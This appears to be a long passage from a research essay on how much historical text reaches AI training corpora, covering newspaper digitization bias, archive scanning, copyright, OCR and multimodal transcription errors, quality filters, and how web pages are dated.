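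The digitized sample over-represents partisan papers. Liberal papers' share of the digitized titles is about 10 percentage points higher than their share of the directory for almost the whole period, and Conservative papers are over-represented by less. Neutral papers are most under-represented between 1850 and 1875, and Independent papers in the last quarter of the century, generally by around 5 points. Together, these two groups made up a third of all titles from 1860 and were the largest bloc by the 1890s. A reader of the digitized papers would therefore overestimate how partisan the Victorian press was.

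The skew affects the text's subject matter as well as its politics. Beelen and colleagues compared the groups' vocabulary and found that words for working-class occupations, such as "miner" and "joiner", were distinctive of Liberal papers. Conservative papers favored "gentry" and "earl", and Neutral papers used an unusual amount of sporting language. A collection with too few Neutral papers therefore probably contains too little about sport. OCR errors add to the distortion because they were more frequent in cheap papers than in expensive ones.

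Beelen and colleagues put the titles in approximate order of digitization to find out how the skew arose. The earliest projects, which served universities, had mostly chosen partisan papers. They think this was an accident, because curators wanted serious papers with long runs from different regions, and those papers tended to be partisan. About a third of the way through the sequence, the share of Neutral titles rose steeply. By then, digitizers were paying more attention to people researching their families and towns, and the collection as a whole came closer to the political mix in the directory.

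Publishers exaggerated in the directory where their papers circulated, and Mitchell left out several suffragette publications that the British Newspaper Archive now includes. The directory also lists titles but not the number of issues, so in any given year a daily that ran for 50 years counts the same as a small weekly. The 20 percent is a share of titles, and the share of printed words could be quite different.

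### Archives and family history

National archives hold mostly unpublished records, and they usually choose what to scan one series at a time. *Digitisation at The National Archives, UK* (Vervoorst and Thompson-Baum, 2017) described how Britain's archive did this. Staff had been copying records onto microfilm since the 1960s. When mass digitization began in 2002, they started with the film because that was relatively cheap, so earlier choices about what to film helped determine what went online first. They then scanned the easiest paper records, which had a consistent layout and needed little or no repair. These included ships' passenger lists and the 1911 census, which alone took about 18 million images.

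Genealogy companies such as Ancestry and Findmypast paid for much of this work. Vervoorst and Thompson-Baum called family history the "bedrock" of the archive's partnerships, which had brought in £80 million of private money by 2017. The digitization program supplied between a quarter and a third of the archive's operating budget. In 2011, the archive told the writer of the genealogy blog Anglo-Celtic Connections, who had filed a freedom of information request, that 26.2 percent of the roughly 80 million documents it had digitized were soldiers' papers from a single series (*TNA on digitized information*, 2011).

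Military records are still a priority. According to the National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), the archive's own digitization department produced about 2.5 million images that year. Ancestry has so far scanned more than 22 million images from Ministry of Defence service records. The National Archives' *Digital Downloads* page offers a million records of people who served in the Royal Navy and related services, and a million wills.

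Records thought to contain few names are digitized later than others. Genealogy companies chose not to digitize the war diaries that British battalions kept during the First World War because they didn't consider them "name rich". The archive that held them digitized almost two million pages in stages, with volunteers putting them in order, and about 14,000 people signed up to tag the contents online. Their 730,000 tags showed that the diaries did contain many names, along with places and dates.

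Millions of scans made for genealogists may add very little to a language model's training corpus. A census return or passenger list has names, ages and occupations but hardly any sentences. A war diary describes what happened to a battalion from day to day, which is much closer to the kind of text a model learns about events from. Companies also transcribe many records only as far as they need to make them searchable, and often keep the results behind a subscription. Genealogists' influence on newspaper digitization was more helpful, because a local paper scanned for its birth and death notices also contains the rest of the week's news.

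### How much of the archives is online

In the United States, NARA's *Record Group Explorer* listed 462 million scans of textual records in April 2026, which is 3.78 percent of an estimated 12.2 billion pages. NARA estimates the total by measuring its records in cubic feet and assuming 2,500 pages per cubic foot. At the same assumed 300 words a page, the scans contain about 139 billion words, slightly fewer than the British Newspaper Archive contains.

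Partners supplied most of the earlier scans. In *National Archives Tops 200 Million Digitized Pages in Online Catalog*, Tudico (2022) put the total at 205 million pages that October, and NARA credited more than 153 million of them to partners such as the genealogy organizations Ancestry and FamilySearch. By April 2026 the total had reached 500 million, including material not included in the count of textual records.

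NARA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets a target of 750 million scanned pages by 2030, with 60 million added in each of the last three years. That would be about 6 percent of its current holdings. At 60 million pages a year, scanning the rest would take almost two centuries. NARA also took in 88,498 cubic feet of new analog records in 2024, or about 221 million pages by its rule of thumb. Even if some of that was film or maps, the number of unscanned pages is probably rising along with the percentage scanned.

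The digitized share of the records in Britain's National Archives depends on the unit counted. The *Unfamiliar with the archives?* page on its website gives the share as "over 5%", but the *What is Discovery?* page lists nine million digitized records out of 22 million in the catalogue, or about 41 percent. The figures probably differ because a one-page will and a thick file of ministry correspondence can each count as one catalogue entry. The lower figure is probably closer to the digitized share of the paper, and so of the text.

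India has gone much further, and ThePrint's *National Archives of India digitises 20 crore pages* (2026) reports that the archive has digitized nearly 60 percent of its 340 million pages. Twenty crore is 200 million, and the archive's *Information Technology* page listed 204,163,325 pages online in late April 2026. The archive started mass digitization only in 2021. It hired a contractor to scan 300 million pages at 600,000 a day, which would take 500 working days.

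The Indian archive's holdings are about a thirty-sixth the size of NARA's, so it can reach 60 percent with fewer than half as many scans. But its progress shows that a national archive can scan most of its paper within a few years if it sets out to scan everything. Scanning everything also leaves less room for bias, because nobody has to predict which series the public will pay to see.

### Manuscripts, languages and African archives

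Manuscripts lag behind print in digitization partly because most of them are unique, so if an archive doesn't scan a parish's only minute book, nobody else can. Archives also have to know what they have before they can choose what to scan. The National Archives' *UK Archives Sector Survey 2025 United Kingdom Report* covers 330 British archives, half of which have no more than about two and a half full-time staff. On average, the surveyed archives had not listed 21 percent of their collections and had put full catalogues online for only 41 percent.

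Scanned handwriting has also been less useful to the people who pay for digitization. OCR can make a printed English page searchable at very little cost, but a person has usually had to read a handwritten page. Funders have also had less reason to digitize texts in scripts such as Arabic or Ethiopic, because recognition software has been less accurate for them and there have been fewer potential customers. A scan without a transcription adds nothing to a text corpus, even though it counts toward an archive's digitized share.

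Money and politics can determine which records in the same archive get digitized. *Introduction to Knowledge Production in the Black and African Digital Humanities* describes the Arquivo Histórico Ultramarino in Lisbon, which holds the correspondence of Portugal's former colonies. Archivists began intensive work on the Brazilian papers in 1983. Portugal and Brazil made it a joint project in 1995, and by 2006 it had produced 31 digital inventories. The African papers had no single sponsor. By 2024, the archive had put all the documents from Cabo Verde online but only some of those from Angola and Guinea. Nobody had digitized or even microfilmed the documents from Mozambique. All these papers had survived equally well, so the difference came from later decisions about which to process.

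The same article describes two sets of records that African rulers in Angola kept for themselves. An anthropologist took the papers of the Dembos states to Lisbon in 1934, and they are now online. The catalogue lists their language as Portuguese, but some contain Kimbundu, a major language of the region. A developer searching for Kimbundu text would miss them. In the 1980s another anthropologist, Éva Sebestyén, found papers dating back to the late eighteenth century in wooden boxes in Angolan villages. Sebestyén photographed and transcribed many of them, but the transcriptions seem never to have been published.

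Most local African archives remain offline, as does much of the national archive in Luanda. Some governments also keep their records closed for political reasons. Donors from Europe and North America have funded many digitization projects, but often to rescue endangered documents rather than to support the archives that hold them. For now, a model trained on digitized records would learn about colonial Angola mainly from letters held in Lisbon. Scanning more of the Lisbon collection would add detail but not many African writers.

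### The twentieth-century gap

Copyright limits the supply of more recent books. In the United States, protection for works published before 1978 can last 95 years, so books from 1930 became free to copy only on January 1, 2026. In Britain, it usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Google scanned many later books too, but it shows only extracts from most of those in copyright, and the public can't download the full text. A developer who relies on public-domain books will have plenty from the 1890s and far fewer from the 1950s, even though publishers issued many more books in the 1950s.

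In the newspaper study, the number of digitized titles falls more sharply after 1900 than the number listed in the press directories. Beelen and colleagues suggest tighter copyright restrictions as a possible reason, but they didn't test this, and digitizers' preference for Victorian papers could produce the same pattern.

Copyright doesn't explain every gap. Riddell and Bassett also summarize a study by Sare, who searched for a random sample of 1,540 US government documents, mostly from the decades after the Second World War. Sare found 53 percent in Google Books and 28 percent in HathiTrust. Federal publications generally have no copyright in the United States, so digital libraries could have shared nearly all of them. The 53 percent is close to the 59 percent that Jones found for the Boston library's older books. The two samples are too different to compare strictly, but they suggest that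 ending copyright early would still leave many twentieth-century documents offline.

### Scanning for AI

AI companies have begun to fund digitization and seek out the text it produces. In June 2025, Harvard's library released the text of nearly a million public-domain books for AI training, through a project that Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund. This made much old text easier to use, but Google had scanned the books years earlier. The release was therefore limited to books already chosen for scanning, and it left out those still under copyright.

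Companies can get around that gap by buying books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also in June 2025, a US federal judge found that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, many of them used, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the originals. The judge ruled that scanning the books and training models on them were both lawful, but did not excuse the company's separate collection of pirated copies.

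Buying used books in bulk could give a company's models much better coverage of the later twentieth century than any public collection allows. It also introduces a new kind of selection, since used-book dealers stock what publishers printed in large numbers and owners kept in good condition. Outsiders can't measure these effects without a list of what the company bought. Anthropic doesn't have to share its scans, so developers of open models and most historians would still lack that coverage.

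The National Archives' *Strategy 2025–2030* includes a plan to make its holdings available for AI to use. In it, the archive also promises more scanning on demand, which would give individual readers more say in what goes online and could add files that no genealogy company wanted. The National Archives says automated traffic has disrupted its catalogue search, and staff have had to manage the bots. Measures against bots could also block the crawlers that gather text for training.

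Recent AI models can read many kinds of old handwriting, which used to require trained readers or software tuned to a particular hand. This makes it much cheaper to extract text from existing scans, and gives archives a stronger reason to scan letters and minute books as well as lists of names. But the models can only read pages that have been imaged, and about 96 percent of NARA's textual pages have no image online.

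## Transcription errors and quality filters

Software makes mistakes when it turns scans into text. These mistakes make the text harder for a model to learn from and make a corpus builder's filters more likely to discard it.

### How a page becomes text

Conventional OCR software cleans up the image, finds the blocks of text, cuts them into lines, matches the shapes in each line to letters, and then puts the lines in order. If it misses the gap between two newspaper columns, it can join part of a sentence about a strike to part of a soap advertisement. It also tends to leave a space where a printer split a word at the end of a line. The cleaning process for *A Language Model from 1913* had to rejoin pieces such as "im" and "possible".

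OCR software makes more errors on old typefaces because most of it was trained on modern ones. English printers once used a long s that looks almost like an f, and German printers used Fraktur, a dense Gothic type. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) also lists brown spots, ink showing through from the other side of the paper, uneven light and physical damage as sources of error. Scans from microfilm give worse results than scans of the printed page, according to *OCR and its problems*, a guide to working with digitized newspapers. Most conventional OCR software fails on handwriting because the letters run together and every writer forms them differently.

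Researchers usually measure accuracy by the character error rate:

character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) / characters in the correct text

*How to do lexical quality estimation* (2016), a study of Finnish newspapers, repeats a rule of thumb from librarians and OCR contractors that 98 to 99 percent accuracy is good and anything below 90 percent is poor. If accuracy is measured by character and the errors are spread evenly, 99 percent accuracy still leaves errors in about 5 percent of five-letter words, and 90 percent accuracy leaves errors in about 41 percent.

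Nobody knows the average error rate for nineteenth-century newspapers, because measuring it would take large sets of accurate manual transcriptions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives a rough estimate for a corpus of Polish text from before 1918. It counts words that look wrong in one of four ways, such as a digit stuck to a letter or a longish word with no vowel. This method flagged 1.83 percent of the scanned words and 0.26 percent of the words in a collection of clean transcriptions. The paper treats the latter as false alarms, which leaves an estimated error rate of 1.57 percent. The true rate is probably higher, since the method can't detect a misreading that produces another plausible word.

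### What the errors cost in training

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compared models trained on conventional OCR of old texts with models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. They did this while developing talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. With the same amount of computation, the models trained on OCR reached only 30 percent of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the OCR with simple search patterns raised this to about 70 percent.

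Their example of bad OCR is a page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, which includes this phrase:

`clothing of a l^^ely e^merald ^reen coloi`

A person who reads "e^merald" on a transcribed page can still tell that the clothing is a lovely emerald green. But "e^merald" breaks into several tokens that seldom occur together elsewhere, so a model in training learns little about emeralds from the sentence. The same page has "Dor(|tliy" for Dorothy. Models learn best the facts that their training text mentions often, and a name this garbled hardly adds to what they learn about the person.

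This page is probably an extreme case, since more than a third of the words in the sentence about the clothing are damaged, compared with fewer than one in fifty in the Polish estimate. Levine and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the percentages, so it is hard to say what a model at 30 percent couldn't do. The improvement from cleaning is encouraging because it suggests that much of the damage came from faults that simple rules can repair, though rules that can delete a stray symbol generally can't restore a missing line.

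The experiment also shows why token counts overstate how much a model can learn from old text. A badly transcribed book still counts in full toward a corpus, and it may add more tokens than a clean copy because broken words take up extra tokens. A model trained on equal numbers of tokens from the 1850s and the 2010s would therefore still learn less about the 1850s.

### Why the damage is uneven

Small type, thin paper and crowded columns make a newspaper harder for OCR software to read, and were probably more common in cheap papers. A model could probably learn more per page from a sixpenny paper than from a penny one, even if a library scanned both in full. Cheap papers were the ones poorer people could afford, so any such loss falls mainly on text written for them.

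Errors also vary with typeface. In *A Benchmark of State-Space Models vs. Transformers and BiLSTM-based Models* (2026), most of the recognition models trained on historical newspapers had character error rates of 1.83 to 2.66 percent on roman type, and the better ones had rates of 3.01 to 3.20 percent on Fraktur. The gap is small because the developers trained the models on both typefaces. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* cites a system that cut errors on nineteenth-century Gothic type by 84 percent after training on suitable examples. Models can therefore learn to read old type when there is funding to produce such examples.

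People have mostly paid for OCR corrections in widely used languages. Harvard's 2025 release of nearly a million books included extra OCR cleaning for only the five most common languages in the collection. About 13 percent of the volumes were in other languages and didn't get this cleaning. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version with a cleaning process that covers about 250 languages. However, the process works on the existing transcriptions, so it can't recover words that the original OCR missed.

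### Transcription by AI models

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can now transcribe pages directly. They usually make fewer errors than conventional OCR, but some of their errors are harder to notice.

*Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (Levchenko, 2025) tested 11 multimodal models on 1,030 pages from Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a character error rate of 3.36 percent. Three conventional systems, tested on a sample of 100 pages, had rates of 21.55 to 45.96 percent. A small specialized model had the lowest rate, 1.83 percent, but training it required 575 hand-corrected pages.

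The multimodal models often modernized the spelling. Books from the 1750s to the 1770s used a letter, ї, that printers gradually replaced with і. Depending on the model, only 2.1 to 30.3 percent of these letters were transcribed correctly, and most of the rest became і. The models also tended to drop a silent letter at the ends of words, which a reform abolished in 1918. This is like changing every "shew" to "show" when transcribing an eighteenth-century English text. The meaning survives, but the transcription would mislead a historian of spelling, and a model trained on it might learn the wrong spelling for the period.

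Some models made the opposite mistake and inserted letters that were too old for the documents. Peter the Great had removed several letters from the alphabet for secular books by 1710, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash added archaic characters about once per document and OpenAI's o4-mini about 0.4 times. When Levchenko described the period to the models in Russian, they kept significantly more of the genuine old letters. Archaic insertions fell from an average of 0.23 to 0.13 per document, but that drop could have been chance.

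Levchenko attributes the modernizing to a century of Russian editions that put older literature into the new spelling. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies could check the training data. Levchenko also argues that models cannot learn to place old spellings in the right period unless their training text carries dates. The study's results don't support so strong a claim. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 inserted no archaic letters at all, so over-aging is evidently avoidable. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

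The usual error rates don't distinguish these mistakes from ordinary ones, because a modernized letter and a misread smudged one each count as one wrong character. Levchenko's companion paper, *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), calls for separate measures for this reason. In the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 9.83 percent on letters specific to the period, almost three times its overall rate.

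Multimodal models make these substitutions because they partly predict what a page contains. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tested seven models on historical texts in two scripts, including editions of ancient Greek. When the wording no longer made sense, the multimodal models lost more accuracy than conventional systems, which rely more on letter shapes. Prediction helps with a smudged word in a familiar phrase, but it makes errors more likely when a name is unusual or a spelling is obsolete.

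At worst, OCR models produce text that is not on the page. Levine and colleagues found that modern multimodal systems inserted modern facts when transcribing old documents, which defeats the purpose of a model meant to know nothing after 1930. They are developing their own OCR system to avoid this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes OCR models that got stuck repeating the same text on blank, damaged or crowded pages. The developers check the image to see whether a page is blank, because the OCR model sometimes generates text for an empty one. They also discard any document with an average OCR confidence below 0.8, which will tend to remove the most damaged originals but is more likely to let through fluent text that the model invented.

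### How filters treat old text

Corpus builders have good reason to filter. If a model learns less than a third as much from garbled text as from clean text, training on it wastes expensive computation. But most filters compare a document with modern prose, so they can reject old text even when the transcription is perfect.

The first filter usually checks a document's language. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 154.56 billion tokens, most of it from historical newspapers and books. The team kept a document if software that examined up to 4,096 of its characters gave at least a 0.65 probability that it was German. OCR errors can lower that probability, especially in short passages. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found that table headings, Roman numerals and other text that OCR often misreads confused their language detector. Only 44 percent of the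 duplicated paragraphs it labelled Danish were in Danish books, compared with 87 percent of those with at least 200 characters. Old spelling probably matters less at this step, since eighteenth-century English still looks much more like English than like any other language.

Other filters apply simple rules about characters and words. Gienapp and colleagues used many tests, including one that rejected documents in which more than 20 percent of the words were likely fragments. *A Language Model from 1913* describes discarding passages with a high proportion of capitals or symbols. These rules catch a lot of bad OCR, but they could also remove price lists, timetables and theater bills that the software read correctly.

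Many corpus builders then calculate perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a small language model. For a text of N tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, split old French books and newspapers into chunks and used models trained on Wikipedia to measure the perplexity of each chunk, keeping those between 10 and 1,000. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200. Models trained on Wikipedia will assign low probabilities to obsolete spellings as well as to OCR errors, so both push a chunk toward the upper limit.

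Lowry-Duda and colleagues show how strongly a text's predictability depends on its date. They scored the Harvard books with a small modern model in bits per byte, the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text, so lower scores mean more predictable text. The median book scored about 2.5 in the seventeenth century, 1.4 in the mid-nineteenth and 1.0 by the mid-twentieth. If an average word takes up six bytes, including the space, these scores convert to perplexities per word of about 33,000, 340 and 64. A limit of 1,000 on that scale would keep the typical Victorian book and reject the typical seventeenth-century one. The French limit isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a different model that divides words into parts, but any fixed limit favours newer text in the same way.

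Worse OCR in older books explains some of the trend, but probably not all of it, because the English books show nearly the same decline even though their OCR confidence scores are fairly steady over time. Subject and style also matter. The English books dated to the 1660s have an unusually low median perplexity because 58 of them are volumes of Massachusetts legislation, with clear print and repetitive legal phrasing. A perplexity filter would therefore be more likely to keep these volumes than the colony's pamphlets.

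The lower limit is meant to catch repetition, but some repetition was in the original document. The most predictable paragraph in the Harvard collection is a column from a 1906 patent index that lists "General Electric Company" over and over.

Developers can partly adjust filters for the age of a text. Gouvert and colleagues set a limit of 2,310 for old American newspapers after inspecting the results by hand, but they used the same range for old French text as for modern French web pages. For a later phase of training, they switched to the OCR quality scores supplied with the documents and kept those that scored at least 90 out of 100. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), which describes a model of nineteenth-century text, the cleaning process replaces the long s with an ordinary one but keeps spellings such as "connexion". This should make a filter less likely to reject the text, without modernizing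 the words.

A quality classifier is a model that scores how closely a document resembles approved examples. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers often use Wikipedia pages as good examples and spam as bad ones, and warns that such classifiers may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular selection of educational web pages, was stricter than most, keeping 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent. A mill worker's letter to the local paper doesn't much resemble an encyclopedia article or a lesson, so it would probably score badly even if the OCR were perfect.

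Deduplication, which removes repeated text, is the only step at which transcription errors can help a document stay in the dataset. Gienapp and colleagues treat two paragraphs as duplicates if 80 percent of their overlapping 20-unit strings match. Suppose the units are characters, and two scans of the same paragraph each have random errors in 1 percent of them. A string will match only if all 20 characters are right in both scans, which has a probability of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. That is below the 80 percent threshold, so the filter would keep both copies. If the scans were clean enough to match, it would keep only the one it processed first, which might be the worse one.

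### Measured losses

Gienapp and colleagues published the share of documents from each source that passed their language, length and quality checks, before deduplication.

| Source | Contents | Documents kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsches Zeitungsportal | German newspapers, 1671 to 1994 | 86.1% |
| ANNO | Austrian newspapers | 86.0% |
| Europeana Newspapers | European newspapers, 18th to early 20th century | 79.9% |
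| DiBiLit | Edited literature, 16th to early 20th century | 99.1% |
| OpenLegalData | Modern court decisions | 99.9% |
| Bundestag minutes | Debates in the modern German parliament | 72.9% |

The filters rejected 14 to 20 percent of the newspaper documents but less than 1 percent of the edited literature, some of which is much older. Bad transcription therefore seems to have caused more of the rejections of old text than age did, although the editors may have regularized some of the literature's spelling. Other factors clearly matter too, since the modern parliamentary minutes had the highest rejection rate. The Europeana archive covers several languages, so some of its rejected documents may not have been in German.

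These losses are probably smaller than those from an ordinary web filter. Gienapp and colleagues set many of their limits from the range of values in their own corpus, which is full of OCR text. Filtering by perplexity and selecting documents with a classifier are the two steps most likely to penalize old spelling. They recorded each document's perplexity but didn't list it as a reason for rejection, and they used no classifier to select documents. Nobody appears to have published rejection rates for historical text under a filter tuned to modern web pages, so the larger loss there is inferred from how the filters work.

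Corpus builders can also remove lines or paragraphs instead of whole documents. The *Wieszcz-XIX* developers found no document that was mostly noise, so they deleted only the bad lines. Lowry-Duda and colleagues kept nearly all the text and labelled each paragraph with its language and its score in bits per byte, so that users can choose their own cutoffs. They also provide a filtered version that drops the most and least surprising tenth of the paragraphs in each book. This rule removes no larger a share of a seventeenth-century book than of a twentieth-century one, but it leaves most of the errors in a book that is garbled throughout.

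## The dates of text in web corpora

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, which need no scanning or OCR. But web pages often lack a year of publication, which even a badly transcribed book usually has. Without dates, a corpus builder can't tell how much text comes from each period.

### Dating a web page

Suppose a local history society typed up a weekly newspaper's 1853 report on a mill strike and posted it online in 2009. The society later moved its site to a new address, where the Internet Archive first saved the page in 2016 and Common Crawl collected it in 2019. The text was written in 1853 and posted in 2009, but a corpus builder can most easily find the 2019 date because Common Crawl records when it collects each page.

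Text can't be newer than the crawl that collected it, but it can be much older. The date on which the Internet Archive first saved a page at the same address is often a better estimate. In this example, that date is still seven years too late for the page and 163 years too late for the words. The saved date can also be too early, because a newspaper's home page may have had the same address since 2001 while its text changed every day.

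Many news sites and blogs print a date on each article, but software has to work out which date on the page is the right one. The society's page would mention 1853 several times and the date of posting once at most, and it might also have a copyright notice that updates every January. Guessing the date from vocabulary would probably put the transcription in the right century, but it could also put a modern essay about the strike in the nineteenth century.

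Some corpora have no dates. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied how web text changes over time. They had to leave out the second version of Nemotron, a large corpus from Nvidia, because it had no date field.

### How recent most pages are

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, made an early attempt to date a web corpus. They studied C4, a set of 365 million English web pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They looked up when the Internet Archive had first saved each of a million randomly sampled addresses. By this measure, 92 percent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and a small but significant number were 10 to 20 years older than the crawl.

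The Internet Archive had saved only about 65 percent of C4's addresses. If the 92 percent figure covers only those, between 60 and 95 percent of all C4 pages could date from 2011 to 2019. The upper end seems more likely because the archive had less time to find newer pages.

Recent pages dominate partly because the web grew and partly because old pages disappear. If someone put up a page in 2001 and stopped paying for the site in 2008, a crawler couldn't find it in 2019. The estimate therefore describes the pages that survived and would be a poor guide to how much people wrote online in 2001.

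The method also can't detect old writing on new pages. The Internet Archive began saving pages in 1996, so a Dickens novel on Project Gutenberg would count as a text from the internet age. Google's patent search supplied more tokens to C4 than any other website, and it includes many patents scanned from paper. Some older foreign patents went through OCR and then machine translation, so the English text is much newer than the invention it describes. The 92 percent is a reasonable estimate for pages, but it doesn't measure how much nineteenth-century prose C4 contains.

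Recent pages also represent countries unevenly. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 of the pages were hosted and found that 51.3 percent were in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many people use foreign hosting companies, so these figures probably understate how much Indians and Nigerians wrote.

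### How web text changes from year to year

Thomas and colleagues sorted the pages in three corpora by the year Common Crawl collected them: FineWeb-Edu, for 2013 to 2025; DCLM-Baseline, another widely used open corpus, for 2013 to 2022; and the first version of Nemotron-CC, for 2013 to 2024. The corpora have different filters, so a trend in all three is unlikely to come from one developer's choices.

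In all three, documents got longer and their text became easier to compress. The mix of topics and the proportions of different parts of speech moved further from their 2013 levels almost every year. The researchers also turned documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averaged them for each year. Within a single corpus, this average eventually moved about as far from its 2013 position as the DCLM and Nemotron-CC averages were from each other that year.

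Some of the drift came from the way Common Crawl collects pages. In 2017, it added addresses within two links of a million popular sites. The number of hosts (roughly, websites) doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora, and the mix of topics changed more than in any other year. A historian who compared pages from 2016 and 2018 without knowing this might conclude that people had started writing about different things.

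The drift in what people write could also be larger than these measurements suggest. A crawl from 2023 includes many pages from years earlier, so crawls from two different years have more text in common than the new writing from those years does.

To see whether the drift affects models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of each corpus. Every model had 411 million parameters and trained on about 8.2 billion tokens. They tested each one on text from every year of the same corpus and measured its loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and is higher when a model predicts worse. Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

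excess loss = (loss on year t after training on year s) − (loss on year t after training on year t)

Suppose a model trained on text from 2014 has a loss of 3.20 on text from 2024, and a model trained on text from 2024 has a loss of 3.05 on the same text (these numbers are invented). The excess loss from training on the wrong year is 0.15.

Models did best on text from years close to their training data, and the excess loss grew smoothly as the gap widened. The loss was larger when models trained on earlier text were tested on later text than in the reverse case, likely because later text contains some of the past. A 2024 crawl includes articles looking back at 2014 and pages that have been online since then, but a 2014 crawl contains nothing about the COVID-19 pandemic. Later writing about the 1850s probably helps modern models with that period in the same way. However, the experiment covered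 only 13 years and measured how well models predicted text, not whether they got facts right.

These results give developers a reason to prefer recent text. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on only the last five years of FineWeb with models trained on everything up to the same date. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the next year's web pages and medical papers, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling older pages less often without discarding them. This suits developers whose users mostly ask about the present, but it would further reduce the share of older writing in the corpus.

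The paper also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, on questions about news articles published from 2007 to 2020. The models could not look anything up, and they scored higher on questions about later articles. This fits with the shortage of older pages, although the later questions may have been easier.

### Historical books and newspapers in open corpora

Developers who want a lot of older writing generally have to add it from sources other than the web crawl. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 2 trillion tokens that are in the public domain or under open licenses. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb and found that less than 2 percent of pages overlapped. One reason is that crawlers mostly collect ordinary web pages, while much of this material is in PDFs or files that libraries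 provide for bulk download. They use the term "open data paradox" for the fact that text anyone may use is hard to find online and even rarer in the leading training corpora.

Two other open corpora include many old books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearly one million volumes that Harvard's library released in 2025. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) combines 30 sources of openly licensed text, four of which are collections of mostly old books. The table compares these corpora with Dolma 3, the corpus used to pretrain Olmo 3.

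| Corpus | Size | Share from historical books and newspapers | Dates of the historical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 1,999 billion tokens | 44% | Largely 18th and 19th centuries; some newspapers as early as 1618 or as late as 1990 |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 242 billion tokens | Almost all, mainly books | 61% of volumes from 1820 to 1919, 7% from other years, 32% undated |
| Common Pile, as collected | 7.6 terabytes | 3.2%, all books | Mostly before 1929 |
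| Common Pile, as used in training | 999 billion tokens | 2.1%, all books | Mostly before 1929 |
| Dolma 3 | 5,930 billion tokens | No separate source | Unknown; the web crawls end in December 2024 |

Common Corpus has by far the most historical text, about 886 billion tokens. At least 370 billion of these come from newspapers, including 199 billion from American papers published between 1690 and 1963. Several of the European collections stop at 1884, because Langlais and colleagues used that year as a safe limit when they couldn't confirm that copyright had expired.

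The Harvard figures cover everything the library listed for scanning, including a small share that it didn't release. They show the twentieth-century gap, with 131,338 volumes from the 1900s but only 3,274 from the 1950s. Even with library catalogue records, Cargnelutti and colleagues couldn't date almost a third of the volumes. Some records had incomplete dates, and for periodicals the catalogue often gave the years of the whole series instead of the year of each volume.

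The old books in the Common Pile made up 7.5 percent of the text after filtering, but only 2.1 percent of the text the model trained on. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on individual sources, tested them on general knowledge and common sense, and gave less weight to sources that produced worse scores. They used only a quarter of the Library of Congress books, but repeated a collection of scientific papers six times. Testing how well models could imitate Victorian writing might have led to very different weights. Among the sources with reliable dates, which exclude the old books, about half the text was created in 2020 or later.

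*Dolma* (2024) lists public-domain books from Project Gutenberg among the sources for the first version of the corpus, but Dolma 3 has no collection of old books.

According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), assembling public-domain books was one of the most time-consuming parts of building the Common Pile. Finding more would require merging records from different library catalogues, which often describe the same book differently.

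Even a large historical collection is small next to the biggest training corpora. Langlais and colleagues report that recent models with published totals trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. If a developer added all 886 billion historical tokens from Common Corpus and used each document once, those tokens would make up about 6 percent of the smallest of these corpora and 2.4 percent of the largest.

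The table has no rows for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies don't publish the necessary figures. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) note that many developers keep their training data secret for competitive reasons. Companies usually give a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data is supposed to end, but they don't say how much of the text comes from each decade, which books and newspapers they have licensed or scanned, or how often they repeat each source.

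### Disappearing pages and blocked crawlers

Some of the web's recent history is also disappearing. Sites close, owners delete pages, and redesigns break old addresses, a process known as link rot. A page can survive in an archive or an old crawl, but the Internet Archive had no copy of about a third of the addresses in C4. If one of those sites closes, the copy in Common Crawl may be the only one still publicly available.

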